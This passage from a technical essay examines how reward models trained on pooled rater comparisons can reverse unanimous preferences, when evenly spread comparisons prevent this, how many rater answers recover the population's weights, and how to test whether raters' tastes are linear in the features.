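When every rater ranks every response, a reward model that can give each response any reward independently never reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward doesn't guarantee this if the developers fix its flexibility in advance. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, they construct a dataset of k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. That is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

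The dataset has two features and three raters. Two raters care only about the first feature, and one cares only about the second. Among most of the responses, those with more of the first feature have much less of the second, so the raters disagree, and the two-person majority tends to favor responses whose features have a lower total. A reward that penalizes both features therefore fits the disputed pairs perfectly, and there are enough responses that no other polynomial of that degree fits them as well.

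Another response has slightly more of both features than its neighbor. All three raters prefer it, but the fitted reward scores it lower. No rater dislikes both features. The lower score comes from a pattern in the responses that happened to be in the dataset.

The same happens with a neural network that has one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The number of responses in the construction grows roughly as the cube of the width. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size can fail in the same way.

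These theorems prove that a bad dataset exists for every reward model of a given size, but not that a given dataset will make a large enough model fail, or that such datasets are common. Reversals do occur in practice, as in the ordinary linear fit to the Habermas Machine data, though they weren't frequent there.

### Evenly spread comparisons

The examples all rely on a lopsided choice of pairs, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a balanced choice removes the problem. Suppose the differences between responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Suppose also that every rater labels every pair, and that at least two raters have weights pointing in different directions. Then minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, produces a reward that satisfies the Pareto principle over all directions.

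The proof uses symmetry. When the differences are spread evenly in all directions, the loss from one rater's labels depends only on the size of θ and its angle to that rater's weights. For a given size, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If θ scored a unanimous direction negatively, some rotation toward that direction would shrink θ's angle to every rater's weights. That would lower the loss on every rater's labels, so θ couldn't have been the minimum.

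For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can work out where the fit ends up. If d is now the reward gap on a label, the loss splits into two parts:

log(1 + e^(−d)) = −d/2 + log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)).

The second part is the same for d and −d, so it doesn't depend on which response the rater chose. Over evenly spread differences, its average depends only on the size of θ. The first part is lowest when θ points along the average of the differences the rater chose, which by symmetry points along the rater's weights. The best θ therefore points along the average of all the raters' weights, after each rater's weights are scaled to length 1. This average is in the permitted cone. For the three raters in Ge and colleagues' example, it is about (−0.12, 0.63), which correctly ranks C′ above C.

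Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example where the directions are evenly spread but the Bradley–Terry fit still fails, because differences in some directions are longer than in others. Developers could fix this by rescaling every difference to length 1 before computing the loss. In the example with one rater and three responses, rescaling alone restores the correct order of B and C, but C's reward is then only about 0.0002 higher than B's.

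Getting evenly spread directions is harder. Two responses from the same language model may often differ in length and format and only rarely in, say, honesty. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for such imbalances and giving more weight to rare directions, or collecting more labels on them. They haven't worked out how many comparisons a finite dataset would need. "Evenly spread" also depends on the units, because measuring length in words instead of pages changes which directions count as common. They leave open whether there is a natural standard for what counts as evenly spread.

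Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out more generally that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because the result also depends on how developers sample the comparisons. In the fits above, for example, the same three raters produce a reward that respects their shared preference or one that reverses it, depending on which pairs they see.

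### One answer per rater, or two

Developers can find the raters' average weights without knowing any individual's weights. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues assume that developers can ask about any direction and that every rater's weights have length 1. Suppose each rater answers one question about a random direction, and the developers record that direction as pointing from the response she rejected to the one she chose. By the same symmetry as before, the average of the recorded directions points the same way as the population's mean weights. Multiplying it by a known constant, about 1.25 times the square root of the number of features, gives the mean itself.

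Like the average utility discussed earlier, a reward with these mean weights satisfies the population reading. With 768 features, I estimate that it takes roughly 120,000 raters to estimate the mean, whose length is at most 1, with an error of about 0.1. An estimate with some error can still fall outside the permitted cone, and would then misorder some unanimous pairs whose rewards differ only slightly under the true mean.

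One answer per rater can't reveal how much raters differ. Suppose half the people in one population like long responses, half like short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half like formal responses, half like casual ones, and nobody cares about length. Any comparison between responses that differ in both length and formality splits each population evenly, so one answer per rater can't distinguish the two populations. Yet making a response longer would please half of the first population, annoy the other half, and leave the second population indifferent.

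Developers could tell the two populations apart by asking the same people to compare a long, formal response with a short, casual one, and then a long, casual response with a short, formal one. In the first population, each person would pick the long response both times or the short one both times. In the second, each person would pick the long response in one comparison and the short one in the other.

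Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person identify the whole distribution of weights. People with opposite weights give opposite answers, which cancel out, so single answers show only how many more people have certain weights than have the opposite ones. If one person's two answers match, so do those of someone with opposite weights, so whether the answers match supplies the missing information. One answer per person is also enough if raters say whether they strongly prefer a response, for almost any threshold of what counts as strong. Anthropic's crowdworkers already gave such ratings.

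Checking whether everybody prefers a single direction therefore takes only one answer from each of many raters. Under the linear model, 300 people can each compare a different pair, on a different prompt, as long as the pairs all differ in the same direction. If all 300 agree, we can be 95% confident, by the earlier formula, that less than 1% of the population dissents.

The same applies to several directions. If everyone prefers both x and y, everyone also prefers every mixture of the two, so the developers don't need to ask about the mixtures. But the uncertainty adds up. If up to 1% of people might dissent on each of ten directions, up to 10% might dissent on some mixture of them.

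As before, rating errors can hide a unanimous preference. With a 2% error rate, 300 people with identical preferences will all give the same answer only about 0.2% of the time.

### Whether raters are linear

All of this assumes that tastes are linear in the features, an assumption that is easy to violate. Someone who likes medium-length responses prefers 200 words to both 100 and 300. If length is the only feature, no weight on it can explain both choices. Adding a feature for the distance from 200 words would solve the problem for this rater, but not for someone whose ideal is 400 words.

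The number of rankings that linearity rules out depends on the number of features. With two features, a linear reward can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten responses. As the weight vector rotates through a full circle, the ranking changes only when two responses tie, and each of the 45 pairs ties twice. If a rater's ranking turned out to be one of those 90, that would be strong evidence for linearity.

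With 768 features, assuming that rewards are linear rules out very little, because a linear reward can normally reproduce any ranking of up to 769 responses. Even if every participant in the Habermas Machine experiments had ranked four statements at random, a linear reward could still have matched each participant's ranking exactly.

Separate pairs are no better for testing whether a rater's tastes are linear. Wendel's formula applies again, with labeled differences in place of raters' weights. If someone clicked at random on 1,536 separate pairs, there would be a 50% chance that some set of 768 weights reproduced all their labels. With 2,000 pairs this would almost never happen, so a rater would need to label about that many before a perfect fit was evidence of linear tastes. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes would fail this test even if their tastes were linear.

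The violation rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report don't settle the question either, because they fitted one reward to many groups of five people. A shared reward can fail even if every individual's reward is linear, because preferences that are unanimous in one group may conflict with those in another. It can also succeed on raters with nonlinear rewards by memorizing their rankings.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) applies the linear model to data from recommender systems and opinion surveys to see how much average utility different voting rules lose. The recommendation features come from collaborative filtering, which typically chooses item features and user weights so that their dot products predict people's ratings. Such features make tastes look as linear as possible. The opinion-survey features come from a language model's embeddings,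 as in the Habermas Machine experiments, and there is less reason to expect tastes to be linear in them.

Hollender and Kraiczy appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their embeddings. Evidence for it would make it more plausible that a principle such as helpfulness is linear, which they need because their voters are mostly principles. A person's taste, however, may combine many such concepts in ways that depend on the prompt. The theorems about linear rewards also assume that the features stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole network and not just the final weights, so the features change during training.

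The best test would be to fit separate weights to each of several prolific raters and see whether a more flexible model of the same rater predicts held-out labels better. The busiest crowdworkers in Anthropic's data may have labeled enough pairs to try this. A more direct test would be to show the same rater many pairs that differ in the same direction on unrelated prompts. A linear rater who prefers the warmer of two otherwise similar replies to a condolence message must also prefer the warmer of two such replies to a question about a tax form.
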